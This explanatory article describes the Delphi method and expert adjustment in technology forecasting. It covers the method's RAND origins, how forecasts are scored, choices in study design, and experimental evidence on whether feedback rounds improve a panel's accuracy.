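# The Delphi Method and Expert Adjustment in Technology Forecasting

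## What are Delphi and expert adjustment?

The Delphi method produces a forecast from a panel of experts who answer questions anonymously. In each round, the panelists answer the same questions and give their reasons, and a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's views before the next round. After the last round, usually the second or third, the facilitator averages the answers and reports the average as the group's forecast. Expert adjustment starts instead with a baseline forecast from a statistical model that extends past data into the future. People who know the situation then raise the baseline, lower it or leave it alone.

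According to *The Delphi method*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey invented Delphi in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, to work on a military problem. Expert adjustment comes from business and economic forecasting, where sales planners and economists revise their models' forecasts.

Agreement, accuracy and usefulness are separate properties of a forecast, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) recounts that RAND's researchers wanted Delphi to make social and technological forecasts more accurate. Since the 1980s, the method's biggest user has been medicine, where a panel drafting a clinical guideline seeks a consensus that no later event will prove right or wrong. *Persistent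 Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) judges a forecast by its usefulness, counting it a success if people make better decisions with it than they would have without it. An inaccurate forecast can meet that standard, but no forecast can meet it if nobody acts on it, however accurate it is.

### An example of each

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. In September 2025 the panelists rated, among other things, vulnerability and responsibility in relation to AI risks on five-point scales, and could add written reasons. In October the researchers showed them histograms of the group's ratings alongside the anonymous reasons and let them revise their ratings. For these ratings the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of responses within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly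 on it, a threshold that measures only agreement.

Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, name four features that make a procedure a Delphi study. Anonymity shields panelists from pressure by a dominant colleague or a majority. Repetition lets them change their minds without losing face. Controlled feedback gives them the views of the whole panel, including its quiet members. The result is a statistical average, so nobody has to negotiate it. Without repetition and feedback, the panel is only a statistical group, whose members make separate forecasts that are averaged without any exchange between them.

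OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments* describes an example of expert adjustment from Australia's Tourism Forecasting Committee. Forecasters at the agency Tourism Australia first ran statistical models on past visitor numbers. A technical committee of researchers, economists and independent advisers then adjusted the results. Finally, the full committee, whose members came from the Treasury, airlines, banks, consulting firms and tourism bodies, made its own changes. Both committees had to reach a consensus, and they did so in meetings, without anonymity, so this was not a Delphi study even though it had two rounds.

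Every month, companies use software to forecast sales. Demand planners, the staff who work out how much to make or stock, then review and change the forecast. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes this routine. Some changes reflect real news from the sales or marketing department. Fildes and Goodwin note that planners also adjust for poorer reasons, such as a large error in the previous forecast or a tendency toward optimism.

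### Why technology forecasts call on judgment

People using their judgment generally do worse than statistical models given the same data. Rowe and Wright attribute this to inconsistency and to difficulty combining many pieces of information. Technology forecasters still rely on judgment because the data are often too sparse or too old for a model to use.

The most common problem is too little data. A straight line and a flattening curve may fit five annual figures for the cost of a new kind of battery equally well, yet give very different costs ten years out. A new kind of product has no sales history. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field by Fotios Petropoulos and colleagues, reports that companies rely mostly on managers' judgment to forecast demand for new products. Formal growth models exist, but forecasters often take the parameters from an earlier product, and they have to use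 judgment to decide which earlier product the new one resembles.

Expert judgment can also help when trends break. Trend extrapolation extends a trend fitted to past data, and it works as long as the forces behind the trend persist. The National Research Council's example is Moore's law, which projects future computer performance from its historical rate of improvement. If the driving forces change, the old data become misleading. A model can also account for a shock only once it appears in the data, while a person can read about a new factory or an export ban the same day and estimate its effect. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) justifies adjusting economic models for much the same reason, since the models capture long-run tendencies and people see recent shocks.

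People do not always notice breaks in a trend, though. British labour productivity grew by about 3% a year between 1950 and 1975, and growth then slowed across many rich countries. The UK's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, started from historical average growth and added judgments about short-term departures from it. The *Forecasting* review reports a later exercise that used average growth over the last four years as the trend. Its typical error (measured so that large misses count heavily) was on average more than 75% smaller than the official one, at horizons of up to five years. A break in a trend is therefore a good reason to doubt a model based on a long history, but a model based on more recent data may fix the problem.

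### What a forecast states and how to score it

The National Research Council's definition of technology forecasting covers a technology's invention, timing, characteristics, performance and rate of diffusion. The answer to most questions on these subjects is a date, a quantity or a probability, and each type of answer needs its own measure of error.

Researchers asking about dates usually ask for the 50% date, the year by which the respondent thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The median expert's 50% date was the end of 2032. Superforecasters, people selected for an accurate record in forecasting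 tournaments, gave a date a year later.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five panelists answer 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2090, the median is 2034, while the mean is about 2045 because the last answer is so late. The median can also take account of a panelist who answers "never", because that answer can be placed last even though it has no numerical value. The quartile range spans the middle half of the answers, here 2031 to 2040. It measures how far the panelists differ, and a narrow range suggests agreement, though the panelists may still be wrong.

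Once a forecast event has happened, the forecast's error can be measured in years. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, subtracts the forecast date from the actual one. If a forecast gives 1990 and the technology emerges in 1987, the signed error is −3 years and the absolute error is 3 years. Both measures are necessary because signed errors can cancel out. If half of a set of forecasts are five years too early and half are five years too late, the average signed error is zero, which correctly shows no overall bias toward early or late dates, but the average absolute error is five years.

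Mullins also classed forecasts as successes or failures, allowing a margin of 30% of the forecast's length on either side. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 therefore succeeds if the event falls between 1997 and 2003. The scheme records separately whether the event has happened, because an event that has not occurred has no date from which to calculate an error, and an average error in years that covers only the events that did occur leaves out what may be the worst misses.

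For a quantity, the absolute error is the gap between forecast and outcome in the original units, and the percentage error is that gap divided by the outcome. If a forecaster expects solar cells to reach 40% efficiency and they reach 36%, the absolute error is 4 percentage points and the percentage error is 4/36, or about 11%. Percentage errors allow comparisons between quantities with different units, such as battery costs and processor speeds, but they penalize overestimates more than underestimates. A forecast of $2 for something that ends up costing $1 is 100% off, while a forecast of $1 for something that ends up costing $2 is only 50% off. Forecasters who know they will be scored this way therefore do best by lowering their forecasts somewhat. The percentage error is also undefined when the outcome is zero.

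Respondents can also attach a range to a quantity. In the institute's survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that a ratio of company valuation to employees would be $13 million or less in 2026, and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. This range expresses a single respondent's uncertainty, whereas the quartile range of a panel expresses disagreement between respondents. The two can differ because experts who are each very unsure may all give the same central number.

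Probabilities are useful for forecasting events that may never happen. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ran from 30% to 81%, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. Because "substantially" is vague, such a question also needs a rule for deciding what counts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the question leaves that decision to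 a panel of five expert mathematicians.

The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 60% and an event that happens:

(0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.36. Lower scores are better in this form, though some papers, including the *Forecasting* review, put a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a convenient baseline. Forecasters also have no reason to misstate their beliefs under this score. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

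A single Brier score means little, since a sensible 60% forecast will look poor four times in ten. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Ranges can be checked the same way. If someone gives many ranges, each with a 25% chance that the outcome falls below it and a 25% chance that it lands above, about half of the outcomes should fall inside. Rowe and Wright report that people make their ranges too narrow. One cause is that forecasters who name a middle value first tend to stay too close to it when naming the extremes.

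Forecasting skill requires more than calibration. A forecaster who gives every new company the average survival rate may be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a strong company from a weak one. Calibration also can't be checked without a record of forecasts whose outcomes are known. According to Sarma and colleagues, the most important weakness of expert surveys on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) is that the experts know the systems but have no track record of predicting this particular event.

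### Random error and shared bias

Averaging many forecasts reduces random error but not the error that forecasters share. Random error is the part of a forecast's error that is peculiar to the person who made it. For example, one panelist may have read an unusually pessimistic paper, and another may have misremembered a figure. Because such mistakes point in different directions, they partly cancel when a facilitator averages the answers. Rowe and Wright give this as the reason statistical groups are generally more accurate than individuals.

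Shared bias is error in the same direction across most of the panel. If nearly everyone expects a technology too soon, the average is also too soon, and adding a hundred panelists from the same background will only make the wrong answer look more certain. Rowe and Wright cite a survey in which 80% of entrepreneurs rated their own chance of success at 70% or better, although the survival rate for new businesses was as low as 33%. Averaging those answers would not remove the optimism. Recruitment can introduce this kind of bias, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are hopeful about their field. Feedback between rounds could in principle correct a shared mistake, but only if some panelist knows better and the others recognize it.

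The Australian tourism committee seems to have had this problem. In 2008 George Athanasopoulos and Rob Hyndman, who later wrote the OTexts account, judged its published forecasts of domestic tourism too optimistic, especially for the long run, and proposed model-based forecasts of their own. They had a stake in the comparison, but data up to 2011 showed that the published forecasts had stayed too high. Two successive committees had agreed on every adjustment. Athanasopoulos and Hyndman don't settle on a cause. The members may have confused forecasts with targets, or the meetings themselves may have encouraged optimism.

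## How does a Delphi study turn opinions into a forecast?

RAND's researchers wanted expert judgments without the kind of meeting Australia's tourism committees used to settle their forecasts. Theodore Gordon, who co-wrote an influential RAND study, writes in *The Delphi Method*, a chapter of the Millennium Project's handbook on futures research, that RAND designed Delphi to remove the pressures of the conference room. Questionnaires reduce those pressures, but the facilitator must then do work that people in a meeting do themselves, such as sharing arguments and reaching a single answer.

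### The bombing experiment

heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes an early trial in 1951, in which Helmer and Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki type the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel consisted of four economists, a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in physical vulnerability. RAND's report stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer published their account in 1963 as *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, which *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* identifies as the first peer-reviewed journal article on Delphi.

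The first anonymous answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, a ratio of 100 to one. After further rounds they ranged from 167 to 360, a ratio of little more than two to one. The panelists may not have produced all of that narrowing themselves, because *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (Dayé, 2020) gives both final and "corrected final" estimates. The attack never came, so nobody could check whether the last range was closer to the truth than the first. The experiment could show only that experts who began far apart could come to give similar numbers.

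### From percentages to a median date

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants, and the outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people per panel answered each one.

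In the first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to name inventions and discoveries that the world urgently needed and that looked feasible within fifty years. They merged the replies into 49 items. In the second questionnaire, the panelists divided 100 percentage points for each item among periods from 1965–68 to after 2013, according to when they thought it would arrive.

From each respondent's percentages, Gordon and Helmer worked out the approximate 50% date. Straight-line interpolation is a simple way to do this. Suppose a respondent gives a development a 10% chance of arriving in 1965–75, 25% in 1975–85, 30% in 1985–95 and 35% later or never. The running total is 35% at the start of 1985 and 65% at the start of 1995, so it passes 50% somewhere in between. If the period begins in year *a* and lasts *w* years, the total before it is *C*, and the respondent gives the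 period itself a probability *p*, then

50% date = *a* + *w* × (0.50 − *C*) / *p*

which here is 1985 + 10 × (0.15 / 0.30), or 1990.

This step discards much of what the respondent wrote. Someone who puts all 100 points on 1985–95 also gets a 50% date of 1990, despite being far more certain. To recover some of this information, Gordon and Helmer also asked the science, automation and space panels for the year by which they were 90% confident. The 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far in the future as the 50% date, so an event with a 50% date 20 years away would have a 90% date about 36 years away.

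Gordon and Helmer then took the median and quartiles of the respondents' 50% dates. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartile range ran from 1972 to 1988. Like most of the ranges, this one extended much further after the median than before it. On average, if the median lay *x* years ahead, the quartile range began about 2*x*/3 years ahead and ended about 5*x*/3 years ahead. A median of 2000, then 36 years away, typically came with a range from 1988 to 2024. The median alone would not show that a quarter of the panel had given 50% dates after 2024.

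### One item through the rounds

After the second questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer judged that the science panel had reached a reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49 items, including the weather forecasts. They announced the consensus and invited objections. They then picked 17 of the other 39 items to pursue. In the third questionnaire, they described the panel's opinions so far on each of the 17, asked for new dates, and asked anyone whose date fell well outside the majority's to explain why. The fourth questionnaire added a summary of the minority's reasons.

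The table follows two of these items, giving the median 50% date and, in parentheses, the quartile range that Gordon and Helmer report.

| Item | Second questionnaire | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control over hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of personality-changing drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

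The estimates for the item on hereditary defects converged, as one would hope. Their median moved by seven years and then did not change, while the quartile range shrank from 51 years to 20. The median for the drugs moved by 67 years in total, longer than the whole period the study was meant to cover.

Changes to the question may be part of the explanation. In the second questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked about popular use of drugs that control personality. They suspected that panelists had read this in different ways, so in the third they specified non-narcotic drugs that society accepted. In the fourth, they also ruled out alcohol and asked about drugs that people take to produce specific changes in personality. A panelist who had first imagined something like mass mind control might reasonably give a much earlier date for widely accepted mood medicines.

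The feedback less obviously explains the last shift. Before the fourth round, the panelists learned that the majority expected the development by 2000. The only argument they saw was the minority's, that it would take fifty years or more because the research had barely begun and public hostility would slow it down. The majority view might have pulled late answers back toward 2000, but it does not clearly explain a median of 1983, and the minority's argument was for a later date.

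The panel also changed after the first round, as some members dropped out and others joined. Gordon and Helmer conjecture that sharper wording helped to narrow the ranges, and they are even less certain about what moved the medians. The sequence 2050, 2000 and 1983 therefore can't be read as the same people changing their minds about the same event.

The same caution applies to the study's overall figure for convergence. Across the questions that the science, automation, space and weapons panels answered more than once, the last quartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. But Gordon and Helmer had dropped some of the questions on which the panels disagreed most, and they say they cannot guess whether those opinions would have converged. Panelists also still disagreed widely on some of the questions that were kept. The science panel's quartile range for the arrival of a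 direct link between the human brain and a computer ran from 1990 to "never".

One panelist objected that some forecasts might change the events they described. If RAND announced that the United States was about to lose the race to the Moon, the country might work harder and win. Gordon and Helmer replied with a mathematical argument. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of the event once RAND has announced a probability of *x*. A consistent forecast is a number *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *x*, and if *f* is continuous, there is always at least one. Suppose the chance of losing is 60% when RAND announces a probability of zero, and each percentage point added to the announcement leads to enough extra effort to cut the real chance by half a point. Then *f*(*x*) = 0.6 − 0.5*x*, and if RAND announces 40%, the real chance is also 40%. Gordon and Helmer took the other half of the objection more seriously,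 that a panelist might distort an answer to influence events.

### Choices in the design

Nearly every part of the 1964 procedure could have been designed differently. Rowe and Wright give advice on the main design choices but warn that it is their own interpretation of a patchy literature. Few experiments have varied one feature of a Delphi study while holding the rest constant.

One recommendation is a panel of 5 to 20 people. Larger panels bring more knowledge but cost more to run, and each new member adds less. Experiments comparing panels of 3 to 11 members found no clear differences in accuracy. Gordon puts the usual size somewhat higher, at 15 to 35, and advises organizers to expect 35% to 75% of invitees to accept. At a 50% acceptance rate, a panel of 20 would need 40 invitations.

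The mix of experts matters at least as much as the number, because a panel from one specialty is likely to share a bias. Rowe and Wright want experts whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem. Gordon suggests drawing a grid with the necessary skills along the top and the candidates down the side, to find gaps before sending invitations. For a crewed landing on Mars, the skills would include planetary geology, rocket design and robotics. Asking each expert to recommend others is common and quick, but it can fill a panel with people who already know and agree with one another.

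An open first round, like the one that produced the 49 items, lets the panel decide what is worth forecasting. Gordon and Helmer had not foreseen several of the panel's ideas, such as national claims to parts of the ocean. An open round adds a step before anyone gives a number, and in most studies the researchers avoid this by writing the questions themselves. Rowe and Wright think an open round would be valuable but found almost no research on it. Gordon describes a compromise in which about ten experts answer an essay question, and the researchers turn their replies into a questionnaire for the main panel.

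People who write the questions can shift the answers without meaning to. Rowe and Wright advise short, exact definitions with no emotive words or irrelevant details. They also advise balanced phrasing, since people respond differently to "60 percent will survive" and "40 percent will die". Where possible, they suggest asking for frequencies instead of probabilities. A facilitator might ask how many of 100 drugs at a given stage of testing will reach the market, instead of asking for the chance that a particular drug will. They also recommend checking that the answers are coherent. For example, a panelist's separate estimates of the chance that each of four rival battery designs will dominate the market should not add up to more than 100 percent, but people's estimates for several alternatives often do.

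### What the panelists see between rounds

In the classic design, the facilitator shows everyone the median and quartiles and asks for reasons only from panelists outside the quartile range. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) writes in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* that these panelists can either defend their answers or reconsider them. Questioning only these panelists saves time, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who disagree, while someone near the median never has to explain an answer, even if it was a guess.

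Rowe and Wright recommend showing the median or mean together with reasons from every panelist. Two panelists may both forecast 2035, one because of a manufacturing bottleneck and the other because of slow regulators, and the rest of the panel would learn from both reasons. Panelists who see only the numbers learn mainly where the majority is, which can recreate the pressure to conform that anonymity was meant to remove. In one of Rowe and Wright's experiments, people who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only averages, but their changes were more likely to improve the forecast.

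Gordon and Helmer reached a similar view when they reviewed their own study. Critics had complained that reporting medians and quartiles was unfair to the lone panelist who might turn out to be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that Delphi in principle rejects an unusual opinion only after its holder has failed to justify it to the other panelists. But they admitted that they had not pressed dissenters hard enough for their reasons or given the panel a proper chance to criticize those reasons. Gordon's later account of the method adds that step. In his Mars example, one panelist argues for a late date because robots can do everything astronauts can, and in the next round another replies that people will be needed on site to build habitats.

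### When to stop and how to average

Rowe and Wright recommend stopping once the answers are stable, which usually takes three rounds after any open round. The panel may still disagree at that point. If half the panel expects a technology in 2035 and the other half in 2060, and both sides have already exchanged good reasons, further rounds can only wear people down. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* lists two other stopping rules in current use, which are to stop when the panel reaches consensus or after a set number of rounds.

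*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises researchers to fix the stopping rule in advance and to report how many panelists left between rounds. Without a fixed rule, a facilitator can stop at whichever round gives the most convenient result. Departures can create the appearance of agreement. If a panel answers 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2090, and the two people with the latest dates leave, the median falls from 2034 to 2031 and the range shrinks from 61 years to 5, even though nobody has changed their mind.

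The last step is to combine the final answers. Rowe and Wright advise giving every panelist equal weight, because it is hard to know who deserves more. Gordon and Helmer had hoped to weight answers by panelists' ratings of their own competence on each question, though they foresaw that people would use the scale differently. Later studies mostly found that self-ratings were poor guides to expertise. Past accuracy would be a better basis for weights, but few panelists have a long record on similar questions. Where such records exist, there is often enough data for a statistical model, which may make the panel unnecessary.

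Rowe and Wright prefer to average the answers using the median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme answers. For the five dates above, dropping the earliest and latest gives a trimmed mean of 2035, about ten years earlier than the ordinary mean.

The resulting number describes the opinion of one panel. Gordon warns that it does not predict what a larger population of experts, or even a second Delphi panel, would say. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* similarly says that a Delphi study can support a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger".

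### Real-time Delphi, policy Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Real-time Delphi has no separate rounds, so panelists don't wait weeks for the next questionnaire. In *Delphi Process*, Brown (1968) expected that each expert would soon have a console connected to a computer, which would calculate the group's response and send it back. The Millennium Project, an international network for research on the future, later built a web version, which can have a worldwide panel. As Gordon describes it, panelists type in their answers, see the current average and everyone's reasons, and can return a minute or a week later to revise.

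The drawback is that panelists no longer react to the same information. Someone who answers on the first morning and never comes back misses most of the arguments available to someone who logs in on the last day. Early answers may also have extra influence, because every later visitor sees an average that includes them. To find out how the feedback changed people's answers, a researcher has to store each person's first answer as well as the last.

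A policy Delphi also runs in rounds, but the panelists judge what someone should do about a problem, so the study produces a set of options with the arguments for and against them. In Gordon's example, the problem is how to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. A small group first suggests measures such as new treaties or surveillance from space. The main panel then rates each measure from 1 to 10 for how effective and practical it is, adds other ideas, and gives reasons for any very high or very low rating. Consensus is welcome but not essential, since a planner may learn more from a clear account of why the experts disagree.

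In a small exercise of this kind, the 1964 study's automation panel rated ten remedies for unemployment on their effectiveness, their desirability and the probability that governments would adopt them. The three sets of ratings were correlated. Retraining and new types of jobs ranked near the top on each, and laws to protect household and service jobs from automation ranked last. Perhaps the panelists expected governments to choose well, or perhaps their preferences influenced their forecasts. Gordon notes that questions about what will happen and what ought to happen may call for different experts. Using separate panels would help distinguish the two explanations.

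The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets panelists talk to each other between two rounds of private estimates. Panelists first research the question and make their initial estimates. For a quantity, each person typically gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. The facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates, usually under code names, and leads a single discussion in which panelists share evidence and clear up different readings of the question, without trying to reach consensus. Each panelist then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the results.

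Panelists who talk to each other can settle a misunderstanding in minutes, whereas Gordon and Helmer needed two more questionnaires to work through the one about personality-changing drugs. But talking also gives fluent and confident people an advantage. Rowe and Wright discuss this trade-off in the nominal group technique, an older procedure in which panelists also estimate, talk and estimate again in private. They found no compelling evidence that the talking made forecasts more accurate than those from standard Delphi, which is cheaper because the panelists never have to meet.

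## Do the feedback rounds make forecasts more accurate?

In most experiments, the panel's average answer was closer to the truth after the last round of a Delphi study than after the first, though often not by much. Further rounds take time and lose panelists, so they are worth running only if they improve accuracy; otherwise, a facilitator could average the first-round answers and stop. But people also improve their forecasts when they answer the same question twice with no feedback, and most of the experiments used students and questions of fact.

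### How agreement can rise without accuracy

Suppose the panelists' forecasts are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, their mean is *m*, and the true value is *t*. Then

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *t*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *m*)²

The squared error of the panel's average equals the panelists' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. This follows from writing each panelist's error as (*xᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*), where *xᵢ* is the panelist's answer, *m* is the panel's average and *t* is the true value, then squaring it and averaging over the panel. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

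Suppose three panelists forecast 2030, 2034 and 2038, and the event happens in 2028. Their squared errors are 4, 36 and 100, which average 46.7. Their forecasts have a mean of 2034 and a variance of 10.7. The squared error of the mean forecast is therefore 46.7 − 10.7 = 36, which matches the square of its six-year error.

Now suppose feedback pulls the answers to 2033, 2034 and 2035. The average squared error falls to 36.7 and the variance to 0.7, so the group's squared error is still 36. The panelists agree more and are individually more accurate on average, but the group's forecast is the same. The narrower range is also more misleading, because the original range came within two years of the true date.

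Feedback can improve the group's forecast only by moving the average, so it matters who changes their mind. If only the panelist at 2038 moves, to 2035, the mean falls to 2033 and the squared error to 25. If instead only the panelist at 2030 moves, to 2033, the mean rises to 2035 and the squared error to 49.

### The experimental record

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) tallies the experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than statistical groups in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They beat ordinary meetings in five studies and lost in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright's later chapter also describes a study by Brockhoff (1975), in which Delphi groups seemed to do better than meetings on almanac questions (facts anyone could look up) but worse on forecasts.

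The 12 favorable studies vary in strength. Five found significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by an amount that could be due to chance. The remaining two favored Delphi only under some conditions. Parenté and colleagues (1984) found that panels got better over the rounds at predicting when an event would occur, but not whether it would. Jolson and Rossow (1971) put almanac questions to a panel of computing staff and a panel of naval personnel. Accuracy rose on questions in a panel's own field and fell on questions outside it.

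The tally comparing Delphi with meetings has a different problem, which is that some of the studies did not measure accuracy on a numerical task. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) removed two such papers, leaving three results in favor of Delphi, one in favor of meetings, and two ties.

Delphi did worse than a statistical group in two experiments. In one, Gustafson and colleagues (1973) had people estimate likelihoods under several procedures. On seven of eight items, the Delphi groups' final answers were less accurate than the same groups' first-round averages. The final answers were also less accurate than those of separate statistical groups on six of the eight items, and slightly less accurate than those from meetings. The first-round comparison is the strongest evidence against the feedback rounds because the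 same people gave both sets of answers, so a weak panel can't explain the decline.

Boje and Murnighan (1982) tested groups of 3, 7 and 11 people. The Delphi groups became less accurate over the rounds on three of four items, and they did no better than people who answered again without feedback. The panelists had seen some written arguments as well as numbers, so a lack of reasons does not fully explain the result. Rowe and Wright suggest that no kind of feedback could have helped these panelists with this task. That may be true, but they proposed it after the results were known.

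*An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (Sniezek, 1989), one of the five studies that favored Delphi over meetings, used real work groups and real sales forecasts. Every group technique in the study beat the average of the members' earlier individual forecasts, which were biased. But one of the two largest improvements came in Delphi's first round, before anyone had seen feedback. Rowe and Wright suggest this may be because people think harder about their answers when they expect others to see them.

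### Second thoughts and other people's reasons

Comparing the first and last rounds can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of thinking again. An experimenter needs a control group that answers repeatedly without feedback between rounds to separate them.

Rowe and Wright's *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996) compared group forecasts of economic and political events under three conditions. In the control condition, panelists answered again without feedback. In the second, they saw the group's means and medians. In the third, they saw other panelists' reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved in all three conditions, and most when panelists saw reasons.

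Panelists who saw reasons made fewer but better changes, while panelists in the other two conditions made larger changes that did not tend to bring them closer to the truth. Rowe and Wright conclude that people change their minds more often to follow the majority than in response to other people's information, but that changes based on information are more likely to be improvements.

Rowe and Wright also found that the panelists who were most accurate in the first round changed their forecasts least in later rounds, so the average moved toward them, as it does in the example above when the panelist at 2030 doesn't move. In 1987, Parenté and Anderson-Parenté had proposed this explanation for Delphi's gains, suggesting that the more expert panelists keep their forecasts while the less expert ones move toward the average.

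It is less clear why the more accurate panelists tend to keep their forecasts. If panelists do so because they are confident, Delphi will improve accuracy only when the confident panelists are also the accurate ones. Scheibe and colleagues (1975) found that confident panelists changed their forecasts less, but Rowe and Wright found no such relationship. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that panelists may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise.

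In the 1996 experiment, the panelists who saw reasons saw no averages, so it did not directly test the usual advice to show panelists both. Best (1974) tested that advice more directly and found some evidence that showing averages with reasons produces more accurate judgments than showing averages alone.

Later work has examined when people change their minds for the better. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found that group size affected how often participants revised their forecasts, but not how much the revisions improved them. Wright and Rowe conclude in their review, *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, that a change of opinion is most likely to be appropriate in a varied group that protects minority views.

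### Meetings, nominal groups and prediction markets

Graefe and Armstrong compared Delphi with three other group methods. They assigned 227 students to 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, with 11 groups for each method. Some groups held ordinary meetings. Others used the nominal group technique, in which members make private estimates before and after a discussion. The Delphi groups completed two rounds on computers, where panelists saw everyone's estimates and comments along with the group's mean, median and spread. The remaining groups used prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose final value depends on the correct answer, and the market price serves as the group's estimate.

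Each group answered ten almanac questions. One stated that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or over in 1900 and asked for the percentage in 2000. The average error was 5.62 percentage points for Delphi, 5.92 for nominal groups, 7.07 for the markets and 7.21 for meetings. The overall differences were not statistically significant. When Delphi and the markets were each compared with meetings on individual questions, the only significant differences were two in favor of Delphi and three against the markets.

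Graefe and Armstrong also checked whether each procedure improved on a simple average of its members' initial estimates. Over all ten questions, only Delphi's improvement was statistically significant, and it was modest. They suspect the markets did poorly because traders could not explain their trades. When a price rises, other traders cannot tell whether the buyer knew something.

Delphi participants reported the most disagreement of any group and also the most confidence in the result. They liked the process less than people who had talked face to face, which may matter to an organization that needs its staff to accept a forecast.

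The results for nominal groups are also relevant to the IDEA protocol, which has the same basic sequence. Before Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, two studies had favored nominal groups over Delphi, one had favored Delphi, and three had found no notable difference. These experiments test only part of IDEA, which has other steps.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial social influence in a laboratory experiment with multiple-choice questions, even though participants saw only a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

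### Convergence in Japan's tenth survey

Large national surveys can show how specialists respond to feedback. Japan's government has run Delphi surveys on science and technology since 1971. The tenth, in 2014, covered 932 possible developments in fields from medicine to space. Respondents estimated when each development would become technically possible and when it would come into use in society. Of the 4,309 people who took part in the first round, 1,933 (45%) returned for the second, after seeing the first-round results.

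Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared the two rounds. The table gives their results as shares of the 932 topics, based on people who answered both rounds. A change in the median or quartile range counted only if it was more than one year.

| Change between rounds | Technically possible | In use in society |
|---|---|---|
| Median moved later | 16% | 17% |
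| Median moved earlier | 8% | 10% |
| Quartile range narrowed | 38% | 48% |
| Quartile range widened | 6% | 9% |

The ranges narrowed far more often than the medians moved, much as in the example of the three panelists. Most respondents did not change their answers. Respondents as a whole kept 85% of their dates for technical feasibility and 82% for social use, and most changes were toward the most common answer.

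Some forecasts converged on round numbers. Many topics had a final quartile range of exactly five years. Among people who revised a date of 2020 for technical feasibility, more switched to 2025 than to any other year. They may have concluded from the feedback that 2020 was too early, but it probably didn't give so many of them a specific reason to choose 2025.

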